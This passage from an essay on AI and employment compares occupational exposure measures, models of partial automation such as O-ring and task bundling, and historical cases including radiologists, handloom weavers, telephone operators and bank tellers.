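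### Twelve occupations on three measures

The table below includes BLS categories that Nordqvist (2026) gives as examples in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, and Microsoft scores from a Chicago Fed slide presentation. It also compares GPT-4's 2023 ratings with new ones that Mouchel and colleagues produced in 2026. The scales differ, so results are only comparable within one measure.

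| Occupation | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | BLS category | Very high |
| Personal financial advisors | BLS category | Very high |
| Web developers | BLS category | Very high |
| Dental hygienists | BLS category | Low |
| Firefighters | BLS category | Low |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | BLS category | Low |
| Farm and home management educators | Microsoft score | 41% |
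| University economics teachers | Microsoft score | 35% |
| Surgical assistants | Microsoft score | 1% |
| Paralegals | Ratings in 2023 and 2026 | 0.53, then 0.86 |
| General pediatricians | Ratings in 2023 and 2026 | 0.48, then 0.05 |
| Court reporters | Ratings in 2023 and 2026 | 0.96, then 0.21 |

Customer service agents and financial advisers are at the top of the BLS ranking and dental hygienists are at the bottom, though all three help one person at a time. Hygienists are in the same category as cleaners and firefighters because their work is physical, but they have little else in common with them. Farm and home management educators, who help farmers and households by advising them on their particular problems, score far above surgical assistants. High-scoring jobs differ from low-scoring ones mostly in whether the worker has to be there in person, and helping seems to have little to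 do with the score.

We can infer rough scores for some jobs that aren't in the table. Home health aides do much the same physical work as cleaners, and also wash and dress people, so they should score low. Hospital nurses should score low for the same reason, though their record-keeping raises their scores a little. Schoolteachers and social workers combine work with documents, explanation and personal contact, so their scores will depend heavily on how a researcher weights those tasks. Therapists are the hardest to place, because their scores depend on how the rater imagines a session.

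Most of these measures concern language models, so they are of little use for judging exposure to robots. An aide's low score means that a chatbot can't do physical work such as bathing someone, but it doesn't show whether a robot could. On that question, Nordqvist cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026. The best system succeeded 89.4% of the time on a set of short manipulation tasks in simulation, but in a 2025 contest with longer household activities in simulated homes, the leading team completed only 12.4% of the tasks.

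### Why the scores differ

Pediatricians' exposure score fell from 0.48 to 0.05 because the method changed, even though AI improved enormously over the same period. Mouchel and colleagues had seven language models rate every task, and gave them recent news and research about AI along with facts about the occupation, such as how often the work happens face to face. Each model had to split a task into two to five parts and rate the whole by the part that takes the most time. If a task consists of examining a child and writing up the findings, faster writing no longer raises the score, because the examination takes more time than the writing. Paralegals' score rose because reading and drafting documents fill most of their time.

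The 2026 models also put fewer tasks in the middle group, which is for tasks that AI could speed up only with software that doesn't exist. GPT-4 had put 41.4% of tasks there, while the newer models put only 12% to 24%. Most of the newer models rated more tasks than GPT-4 did as ones AI could speed up directly. So the lower totals in the new index don't mean that AI can do less than researchers thought in 2023.

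The 0.05 figure may be too low. Mouchel and colleagues set each model's weight by fitting the results to Claude usage. More than nine tasks in ten show no usage, so the fit gave half the weight to the model with the lowest ratings. Some of the resulting zeros are plainly too strict, since the index gives a zero to 304 of the 1,288 tasks for which people are known to use Claude. Most of these 304 tasks involve some drafting or record-keeping, though their main difficulty lies elsewhere, and much of a pediatrician's work is similar.

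Steele and Cruz compared seven exposure models, including one they built from Claude and ChatGPT usage, and found that the models disagreed markedly. They suggest averaging several models, which cancels out some quirks but can't correct a mistake that all the models share. Nordqvist describes a Budget Lab at Yale analysis of seven measures, which agreed closely about plumbers and disagreed most about occupations near the top of the exposure scale. We can therefore be fairly confident in the estimates for home aides and much less so in those for therapists or university lecturers.

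Exposure ratings and AI usage differ most for tasks that involve relationships. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 workers about 171 tasks. Workers associated the less exposed tasks with emotional awareness, meeting people in person and building relationships, and the more exposed ones with creativity, happiness and freedom. The study measured exposure by how closely a task matches AI patents, so a low score may mean only that few inventors have filed patents for tasks such as comforting people. The findings therefore give only some support to the idea that AI will leave the human side of work alone.

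Some teachers and advisers score high on exposure in the usage data, but a Microsoft score can't show whether AI is helping them do their jobs. The score could rise when a teacher has Copilot draft a worksheet, and also when a student asks Copilot instead of the teacher. For the teacher, the first is augmentation and the second is closer to automation. Anthropic's measure separates the two kinds of use, but from the point of view of the person typing, who may be the helper or someone who would otherwise have paid one.

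### Scoring what people add

Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon, of the MIT Sloan School of Management, rate how much a task draws on abilities that they think people have and AI lacks, rather than what AI can do. Their score is called EPOCH, after five groups of abilities: empathy, presence, opinion (which includes judgement and ethics), creativity, and hope (which includes vision and leadership). They expect AI to complement workers on tasks with high scores. Helping jobs naturally score high on these abilities.

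The approach fills a real gap, because an exposure score of 0.3 doesn't show whether the other 0.7 is irreplaceable or could be automated by next year's model. But EPOCH depends on the list being right, and Loaiza and Rigobon chose the five groups by argument, much as Frey and Osborne chose social and creative intelligence in 2013. If the claim is that software can't do tasks that call for empathy, the emotional intelligence tests and the donation experiment already cast doubt on the "E" for short conversations. The "P" has held up much better, because a chatbot cannot be in the room.

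Loaiza and Rigobon also report that occupations with high EPOCH scores have tended to gain jobs. This is weak evidence that the qualities EPOCH measures cause job growth, since many of those occupations are in health care, which grows for other reasons. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) attributes the expected growth there to an ageing population and more chronic illness.

The score also mixes up what machines can't do with what people would rather get from a human. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) keeps them apart. It assesses whether AI can perform a meaningful share of an occupation's tasks, and treats customers' wish for human contact, the need for someone accountable and the need for physical presence as reasons why people may stay in the job even if it can. OpenAI has an obvious interest in reassuring workers, but the separation is sound, and it matches the difference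 between premises 2 and 3.

### Which helping jobs are less exposed

The claim that the helping professions are less exposed to automation is wrong as a generalization. It holds for people who work mostly with their hands or at a bedside, such as home aides, hygienists, surgical assistants and probably most nurses and doctors, but not for paralegals, financial advisers and customer service agents. Legal occupations average 0.60 in the new index by Mouchel and colleagues, up from 0.49 in the 2023 ratings, while the average for all occupations is about 0.25. Teachers, social workers and therapists are somewhere in between, and their scores rise or fall with researchers' assumptions that have little to do with AI.

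Low exposure also tends to go with low pay, as it does for home aides. In the 2023 ratings, the best-paid fifth of American workers had an average score of 0.50 and the worst-paid fifth 0.18. In the new index the figures are 0.42 and 0.09, so the ratio has grown from about three to about five. The best exception is in health care, where Steele and Cruz found the strongest combination of higher pay and lower exposure of any field.

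## What happens to a job when part of it is automated

An employer who automates the exposed part of a job still has to decide how many people to keep for the rest, and what to pay them. In May 2026 Amodei, who had earlier warned of heavy losses in entry-level office work, was more hopeful, saying that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job". The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, describes two possible outcomes. Lawyers freed from reading documents might serve their clients better and attract more of them, or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers doing it.

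### A caseworker's arithmetic

If an agency's 100 caseworkers each spend 60% of their time on records and 40% with clients, software that does all the records cuts a ten-hour case to four hours. Each caseworker can then handle 2.5 times as many cases. The number of caseworkers the agency needs depends on how many cases it takes on.

| Cases, compared with before | Caseworkers needed |
|---|---|
| The same number | 40 |
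| 1.5 times as many | 60 |
| 2.5 times as many | 100 |
| 3 times as many | 120 |

The job loses 60% of its workers only if the number of cases stays the same. Employment holds steady if cases grow to 2.5 times their old number. If cases grow by half, which would be a large increase for most services, employment still falls to 60% of its old level.

Whether automating part of a service that people buy adds or removes jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. The economist Alex Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that a cheaper service leads to more hiring if the elasticity is above one and to layoffs if it is below one. In the caseworker example, if the price of a case falls by the same proportion as the hours it takes, employment becomes 2.5^(ε − 1) times its old level, where ε is the elasticity.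 An elasticity of one therefore leaves employment unchanged. The row with 1.5 times as many cases corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.44.

Most caseworkers work for agencies that don't sell anything, so the elasticity depends on how the government sets the budget. The government can keep the budget fixed, so that all 100 caseworkers stay and take on more families, or cut it to what it now costs to serve the current families.

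The agency could also use the time saved to give each client more attention. If each case took six hours instead of four, the agency would need 90 caseworkers instead of 60 to handle 1.5 times as many cases.

### When the quality of tasks multiplies

The table treats records and client visits as separate, as though automating one did not affect the value of the other. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) drops that assumption. It starts from a model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task ruins the whole product.

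Suppose a job has five tasks, each scored for quality from 0 to 1, and the quality of the result is the product of the five scores. A worker who scores 0.9 on every task produces a result of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Now suppose machines take over four of the tasks and score 0.99 on each. The worker can spend her whole week on the fifth, and improves from 0.9 to 0.95. The result is 0.99⁴ × 0.95, or 0.91.

Her skill at the fifth task is also worth more now. When the other four tasks multiplied to 0.66, improving the fifth by 0.01 added 0.0066 to the result. Now that they multiply to 0.96, the same improvement adds 0.0096, almost 50% more. Automating most of a job can therefore raise the wage of the person who does the rest. But once a machine can also do the fifth task at 0.99, the result is 0.95 without her and 0.91 with her.

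The gain from extra attention is the least certain part of the model. In the version Imas explains, the quality of a task grows in proportion to the time the worker spends on it. Automating one of five tasks then raises output even if the machine does it only 41% as well as the worker did, because spending 25% more time on each of the other four multiplies their combined quality by 2.44. That is hard to believe for jobs that involve helping people. A nurse with 25% more time is not 25% better at everything, and a medication list full of errors can kill a patient even if the nurse is attentive at the bedside.

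Gans and Goldfarb draw two conclusions that don't depend on the exact numbers. When the tasks in a job depend on each other, exposure scores that average over them will overstate job losses. Automating one task also changes how much an employer gains by automating the next, so employers may adopt tools in large batches even while AI improves smoothly.

*Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, gives another reason to expect jumps. Doing one task often makes people better at related ones. A caseworker who writes her own notes may remember the family better, so she might keep writing some of them even if software could write them all. Automating the first few tasks would then change output very little, and automating the rest would change it much more. There is also some evidence that the order of the steps matters. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining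 Work*, found that AI does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered among steps it can't, presumably because someone has to hand over and check the work each time.

### Jobs with only a few tasks

A low exposure score can be misleading too. Imas gives the example of a company that could automate one task in a job for $10 million. If 19 other tasks still need a human, the company spends the money and still has to pay the worker. If no other task needs a human, the company saves the entire wage. Companies therefore have the most reason to automate jobs with very few tasks, even where AI can't do those tasks yet.

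Imas's main example is the roughly three million Americans who drive trucks. A long-haul driver's job is mostly driving, while other people handle loading and logistics. A management consultant has seven or eight tasks that depend on each other, from data analysis to calming a nervous client, and scores much higher on exposure. But reliable self-driving trucks could eliminate the driver's job, while a consultant who uses software to make slides still has many other tasks to do.

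Home aides and ward nurses have many different tasks, most of them physical, so automating one or two would not remove the need for a person. A hospital interpreter has essentially one task, and so does a therapist who sees clients only online, apart from writing notes. If a researcher gives therapists a low exposure score because a session needs a human presence, the score for the whole job depends on that one judgement.

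### Expert and inexpert tasks

Pay depends on how many people can do the work that remains. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two office jobs that looked equally doomed forty years ago because both consisted mostly of routine tasks that computers could take over.

Automation took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving harder work such as finding out why two sets of accounts don't match. Fewer people could do that work, so wages rose by 39% and employment fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over the tracking and pricing that had required training, leaving counting and shelving. Many more people could do those tasks, so wages fell by 13% while employment grew by 175%.

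Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured how expert a task is by how much rare, specialised vocabulary its official description contains. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18% and its employment tended to fall.

Easier entry can't explain all of the 175% growth in warehouse employment, because people also started shopping online. Vocabulary also seems a poor measure of expertise in helping work. "Comfort a grieving family" contains no technical words, but nurses take years to learn to do it well.

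When AI automates about half of a caseworker's job, the effect on caseworkers depends heavily on which half. If software handles the records, caseworkers still decide whether a child is safe, and the agency needs experienced people for that. If AI instead reads the file and assesses the risk, and caseworkers only make the visits and report what they see, the agency could hire people with much less training and pay them less.

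AI is already good at some of the most expert parts of the helping professions, such as legal drafting. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, suggests in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* that a nurse practitioner using AI to help with diagnosis may handle cases that used to need a doctor. That would be good for nurse practitioners and probably for patients, but it could lower doctors' pay.

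People in the same occupation can also fare differently. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) projects that in exposed jobs, workers whose strength is processing information will lose earnings and those who are good with customers will gain. AI can also let one worker take over another's task. A lawyer who uses AI to search documents keeps her job, but the paralegal who used to do the search may lose theirs. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) presents a model in which what protects the senior job eliminates the less expert one beside it.

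### Messy jobs

Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu have made the fullest argument that partly automated jobs will survive. Their book, *Messy Jobs: The Work That AI Cannot Reach*, launched in June 2026. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) sorts occupations by how much it costs to separate a task from the rest of the job. In a weak bundle, separation costs little, so AI takes the task and the human's role shrinks. In a strong bundle, it costs a lot, so AI helps with the task but the human still sells the whole service.

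Booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's job, and US employment in the trade is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The agents who remain plan complicated trips and charge for advice, and their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Frey and Osborne's model gave accountants a 94% probability of automation, but the US now has 1.6 million of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that their employment would grow 5% by 2034, while employment of bookkeeping clerks would fall 6%.

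The theory is only useful if we can recognise a strong bundle in advance, because it is easy to explain afterwards why one job shrank and another didn't. "The task is not the job" gives three signs of a strong bundle.

- **Nobody can predict which tasks a customer will need.** A call about a small fault may turn into a serious dispute, and passing it back and forth between a machine and a person is expensive.
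- **Doing one task improves another.** A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better.
- **Nobody can tell afterwards who caused a mistake.** If AI drafts an audit and a person signs it, banks and regulators want the person to answer for it.

A child protection social worker meets all three conditions. She can't know before a visit whether it will be routine, what she sees in the family's kitchen affects her report, and the judge expects her to defend that report. An online therapist meets the second and third conditions, but the second protects her job less because a chatbot could both hold the conversation and remember it.

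Customer service is a surprising example of a messy job. Wu spent time at a customer service company in Hangzhou that had used its own specialised AI model for two years and still needed human agents. They were better at noticing what customers left unsaid and at avoiding conversations that end up on social media. A manager there said that separating out the routine calls would take "frequent switches between the AI and human modes". One company is limited evidence, though, and the handovers are only a problem because the AI can't handle the difficult calls.

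Garicano expects most careers to be in this messy middle but says there is little good research on which bundles will survive, according to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk he gave in July.

### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most, and ten years have now passed.

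The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade, according to an economist quoted in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay rose 9% in a year to reach $571,000 in 2025. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a lower figure of $520,000 for 2025, still 48% more than in 2015. Hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, slightly more than the year before, but the share they filled fell from 98.4% to 97.6%, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026).

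Hinton has since said he was talking only about analysing images. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time doing that. They spent the rest supervising scans, teaching, and talking to other doctors and sometimes to patients. If software took over all of the image reading, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many cases. If demand grew by 25%, as caseloads did between 2018 and early 2025, hospitals would need a fifth fewer radiologists, even though software had taken over only 36% of their work.

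Radiology hasn't shrunk, mainly because AI has not taken over the reading of scans. Roughly half of US radiologists use AI at all, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion article in a radiology trade publication. Mousa explains that most approved products look for one condition in one type of scan, and that their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at hospitals that didn't supply the training data. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Radiologists' high pay also reflects a shortage of them, which RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* attributes to early retirements, an ageing population and a lack of federal money for training places.

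Hospitals' switch from film to digital images around 2000 is a better test of how faster reading affects demand. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs, and that the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Results came back in half the time, so doctors ordered scans they would previously have skipped.

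The O-ring model can also be too optimistic. Gans and Goldfarb assume that people do their remaining tasks better when a machine does some of the work. But in a 2004 experiment, breast screening specialists who used computer prompts found barely half of the cancers in a set of mammograms, while a separate group reading the same films without prompts found 68%. Many of the specialists with prompts seem to have been reassured when the software marked nothing.

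That software was crude, and today's is much better. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI read the mammograms first. Radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do, and screening found 29% more cancers without an increase in false alarms. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a British trial of 700,000 women that is now testing whether software can replace the second of the two people who read each mammogram. The limit of one condition per product is also disappearing. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) covers an experimental system from Aidoc that drafts whole reports from CT scans and chest X-rays.

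Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, thinks they "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". The AuntMinnie article disputes that. The radiologists most at risk would be those who read scans remotely all day. As a reader of Mousa's essay objected, many radiologists now work that way and hardly ever speak to a patient, so the 36% figure doesn't describe them.

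The last ten years therefore provide little evidence about what happens to radiologists once machines read the scans, but they show that a decade can pass between a machine doing well on a test and an employer giving it the task.

### Customer service agents with an AI assistant

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a large call center that gave its customer service agents a generative AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, *The Jagged Global Economy*, 2026), and the less experienced and less skilled agents gained most.

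This is augmentation, because a person still handled each conversation, but it can still reduce employment. An agent who resolves 15% more problems per hour needs 13% fewer hours for the same number of problems. Demand for this work probably responds little to price, because customers don't have more problems when the helpline gets faster. A company might offer support to more customers or answer the phone at night, but in most cases it would need 15% more calls to keep the same staff. The study measured how much agents got done, but not how many the company went on to employ. BLS projects that the occupation as a whole will shrink.

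Since novices gained most, the assistant seems to have supplied some of the expertise that experienced agents built up over years. In Autor and Thompson's terms, the job then becomes easier to enter. That helps people who need a first job, but experienced agents have a weaker case for a raise when a beginner with the software is nearly as good. I expect something similar in any helping job where the assistant gives good advice during the conversation, such as on a crisis line or in a benefits office.

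Garicano draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the study in Silicon Continent's *A New Year’s letter to a young person*. He thinks a junior agent becomes more effective as the AI passes on what senior agents know, until the AI is good enough to replace her. He says workers in simple jobs will become more productive and richer "until their work is worth nothing".

### Whether the human part is temporary

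All of these arguments assume that some part of the job remains human, and the worry about simple jobs applies to complicated ones too. A reader of Imas's essay pointed out that if employers gain little until they can automate the final task, a job could look secure for years and then disappear almost overnight. He described the O-ring message to office workers as "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". Gans partly agrees. He writes that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict, because the worker may be more valuable but the employer also has a better alternative to her. Autor and Thompson also take seriously the possibility that machines will make human expertise economically worthless.

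One reply is that the last tasks will take a very long time to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI improves by learning from data, and finds that even when machines eventually do everything, the share of tasks left to people declines more and more slowly. (If the share fell in inverse proportion to time, for example, it would halve between year 10 and year 20 and then take another 20 years to halve again.) This result is about the whole economy, so it gives little assurance to people in any particular occupation. Wages in the model also stagnate in the long run, so people might keep some of the tasks without sharing in the growth.

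Garicano replies that organisations need someone with the authority to decide, whom others trust and can blame, sue or fire. The company registers, professional licences and courts that make this possible for people took centuries to build, and nothing equivalent exists for AI. This is a serious point about judges, doctors and social workers. But the need for accountability protects the job of the person who signs off on decisions, not necessarily the jobs of the people who used to do the work, and one person may be able to sign off on many cases.

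The bundle argument is weaker against this worry than it first appears. In Garicano, Li and Wu's model, AI either helps with one of two tasks or takes it over while a human does the other, so the human always has some work left. If AI could do both tasks, the same reasons for keeping them together would favour giving it the whole job. If handing calls back and forth is expensive, it is cheapest to let the AI take every call. If talking to a patient improves the reading of the scan, an AI that does both will read scans better than one that only reads them. A strong bundle therefore protects people while AI is bad at something essential in it, but speeds up their replacement after that. Home aides will probably keep that protection much longer than online therapists.

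Rising pay is a poor guide to which of these jobs are safe. The O-ring model predicts that wages can rise until the last task is automated, so radiologists' record salaries are what we would expect whether or not their jobs are safe. This makes it hard to choose a career that requires long training, such as radiology, where residency alone takes five or six years.

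## Past occupations that machines took over

Economic historians know how automation turned out for handloom weavers and telephone operators, and the outcome for bank tellers is becoming clear, though nobody knows yet how it will turn out for radiologists. Weavers weren't helpers in the narrow sense, since their cloth was equally useful to any customer. They are relevant because their pay collapsed even as demand for cotton cloth grew enormously, which is a problem for premise 4. Operators and tellers dealt with the public all day, so their history tests whether personal contact protects a job.

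### Handloom weavers

Spinners turn raw cotton into yarn, and weavers turn the yarn into cloth. Machines changed spinning first. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 it took 300, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024).

Someone still had to weave all this cheap yarn by hand, so weavers did very well for a while. The trade was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so it drew in thousands of people, including many former spinners. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned 93% more on average than they would have if the pay pattern of the 1770s had continued. As the O-ring model would predict, hand weaving became more valuable when machines did the spinning well.

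Weaving was mechanized next, starting with a power loom that Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, built in the 1780s. He spent about £30,000 on the project and never made a profit from it. William Horrocks patented a better design in 1802, and a few factories installed it. The women who worked these looms earned less than handloom weavers.

The pay figures below come from Acemoglu and Johnson and the rest from Allen. Pay is in old pence, 240 to the pound.

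| Year | Handloom weavers | Their weekly pay | Power looms | Share of cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | Hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 75 (in 1830) | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | | 400,000 | 100% |

Tawil uses hand-weaving to illustrate what happens when demand for a product is relatively fixed, but demand for cotton was far from fixed. Britain's raw cotton imports rose from 26 million pounds a year in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s. Growing demand didn't protect hand-weavers' jobs, because power looms eventually made the extra cloth.

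By 1820, weavers' pay had already fallen by nearly 60%, though power looms made only a tenth of the cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson blame the spread of the power loom, which clearly explains why pay never recovered, but much of the early fall may have happened because anyone could enter the trade. The number of handloom weavers rose by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820. Home care could become crowded in the same way, since it is also in growing demand and quick to learn.

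The number of weaving jobs showed little sign of trouble until the 1830s, but weavers' earnings fell much earlier. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Weavers reportedly worked four days a week in the good years and six days of 14 to 16 hours by the 1830s.

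The historian David Landes thought hand weavers stayed in their trade because they were too attached to their independence to accept factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson give more weight to the lack of other work. Factories employed only 11,000 power-loom weavers in 1820, machines already did much of the spinning, and no other industry was booming. Allen finds that by the middle of the century, a building labourer in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver.

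Weaving did recover as an occupation, but only decades after the collapse, too late for most of the handloom weavers who had lost their living. James Bessen (2015) of the Boston University School of Law writes that power looms eventually eliminated 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers rose over the nineteenth century and their wages climbed steeply towards its end. Because each yard then took only 2% as much labour, sales of cloth had to grow fiftyfold just to keep employment level.

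The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers. Two years later he added a chapter to his main work saying that his opinion had undergone "a considerable change".

Allen argues that the power loom became profitable when it did partly because hand weavers were so expensive. Horrocks' loom passed the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, against 65 for a good hand weaver. But Allen calculates that a loom needed only 33 passes a minute to break even at the prices of 1800–17. If weavers had earned what they did in the 1770s, relative to labourers, it would have needed about 70, a speed that power looms reached only around 1820. He concludes that without the weavers' golden age, perhaps nobody would have paid to develop the machine.

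The argument that high wages lead employers to replace workers with machines depends on a cost model with many assumptions, but Ireland offers some support for it. Linen weavers in Ulster still worked by hand in the 1840s, although machines had already taken over cotton weaving in Britain and power looms needed only small changes to weave linen. Irish labour was too cheap to be worth replacing. After the Famine reduced the number of workers and wages rose, Ulster's manufacturers bought power looms.

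If Allen is right, a shortage that raises the pay of skilled people also increases the incentive to replace them with machines. Radiologists and senior lawyers are in that position now. Home aides are more like the linen weavers of Ulster, since their low pay gives employers less reason to buy robots.

### Telephone operators

Until about 1920 most American telephone calls went through an operator, who connected them by plugging wires into a switchboard. Nearly all operators were young women. Telephone companies looked for a pleasing voice, courtesy, and a disposition "not easily ruffled by irritable customers", as a government report later put it. The work was repetitive, but operators solved each caller's particular problem, so they fit the narrow reading about as well as customer service agents do.

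Telephone operating was also one of the most common jobs for American women. In 1920 AT&T, which ran most of the telephone network, was the country's largest employer, and operators were about half its workforce. Up to 40% of them left each year, so many women held the job at some point, including perhaps 15% of white, American-born women born around 1900, according to *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024).

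Dial telephones let callers connect their own calls without an operator. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses to the telephone exchange, where they moved a series of switches to connect the line to the right telephone. The technology dates from the late nineteenth century, and *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T took nearly a century to replace its operators with it.

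AT&T automated operators' work with dialling mainly because demand for telephone service was growing. Ten subscribers can form 45 pairs, but a hundred can form 4,950, so operators' work became more complicated much faster than the number of customers grew. AT&T was reaching the limits of its switchboards and needed ever more women to run them.

The effects of the switch are also unusually easy to measure, because the telephone company converted everyone at once in most smaller cities, and the date varied a lot between similar places. After two or three years of preparation, engineers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected them to the new equipment. This "cutover" took a few minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until March 1939.

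Feigenbaum and Gross used AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find when cities switched to dialling. They compared 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that had switched by 1940 with about 2,600 that had not, and adjusted for population because larger cities tended to switch earlier. Young women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups before the switch, so dialling probably caused any difference that appeared afterwards.

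The number of young telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after a cutover and did not recover. Companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, but these harder tasks went to older, more experienced women.

#### What became of the operators

These women were hard to follow over time because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had put online to trace more than 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later. They compared operators in cities that had switched with those in cities that had not, and with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods.

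Women whose city had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years on, a drop of roughly a third. Operators who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among the women who kept working, the risk of being in a lower-paid occupation rose by about 10 points, and their occupations paid about 5% less on average. (The census did not record wages until 1940, so this compares typical pay for each occupation, not what each woman earned.)

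A 1933 US Labor Department report describes a survey of 78 telephone operators in two cities, taken a year after they had lost their jobs. The telephone company had taken back 18 of them, and 33 had found work elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories, restaurants and hospitals, or at private switchboards. Many had spent time unemployed and then accepted lower wages.

#### What became of the women who came after them

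Young women who reached working age after the switch to dialling did much better. About 40% of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 had jobs, and the switch made no detectable difference to that share. The estimate is imprecise and only narrowly rules out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. But the occupations that grew were ones that such women usually entered. Among those who worked, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5.

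Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Doctors, for example, began to hire stenographers to take notes about patients. These jobs were new work in the sense used in the first section, although the tasks were old. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell, but they could not rule out a change of up to 10% in either direction.

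Teaching and nursing did not grow significantly after telephone exchanges replaced operators with machines. Both were already common jobs for women, and they are the kind of work that people displaced by AI are supposed to move into. Instead, the younger women often became waitresses and the slightly older ones typists, a job that computers later made rare.

Cutovers did reduce young women's employment in the cities where the Great Depression hit hardest. Cities dominated by manufacturing, which mostly hired men, also did worse. New kinds of work for these women appeared only where local employers were growing.

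Imas gave a gloomier version of this history in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that operators found other work but at lower salaries, and were mostly underemployed. This is roughly right for the women who lost their jobs, but not for those who entered the labour market later. The change also took longer than the twenty years he gave. Only 60% of telephones in AT&T's network had dials by 1940, and the last ones switched in 1978.

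Most of these job losses don't show up in national totals. The census counted about 140,000 telephone operators in 1920, including those at private switchboards in hotels, hospitals and large firms, and about 194,000 in 1940. The occupation grew because the number of telephones had increased so much, even though women in hundreds of cities had lost their jobs to automation. At telephone companies, women under 26 held about two thirds of the operator jobs in 1920 but little more than a quarter by 1940.

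### Bank tellers and cash machines

People who expect AI to spare jobs often mention bank tellers. In *Vanguard Chief Economist*, an article for *Fortune*, Schickling (2026) uses them to argue that the familiar prediction of permanent job losses is too simple. The bank teller example comes largely from Bessen.

US banks installed their first cash machines in the 1970s and added them quickly from the mid-1990s, until there were more than 400,000. The machines dispensed cash and took deposits, two of tellers' most common tasks. Yet the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School.

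Bessen gives two reasons. First, cash machines made branches cheaper to run. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004, so banks opened more branches to compete for customers, and the number in urban areas rose by 43%. Second, the tasks that remained became more valuable. As tellers spent less time handling cash, they got to know customers, especially small businesses, and sold them loans and other profitable services.

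The first reason explains less than it seems to. On Bessen's figures, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 while the number of urban branches grew by 43%, so the total number of urban tellers fell by about 7%. The extra branches roughly offset the teller jobs lost to the machines but did not produce a boom. Cheaper branches also weren't the only cause of the expansion, because during the same period US law loosened its limits on where banks could open branches.

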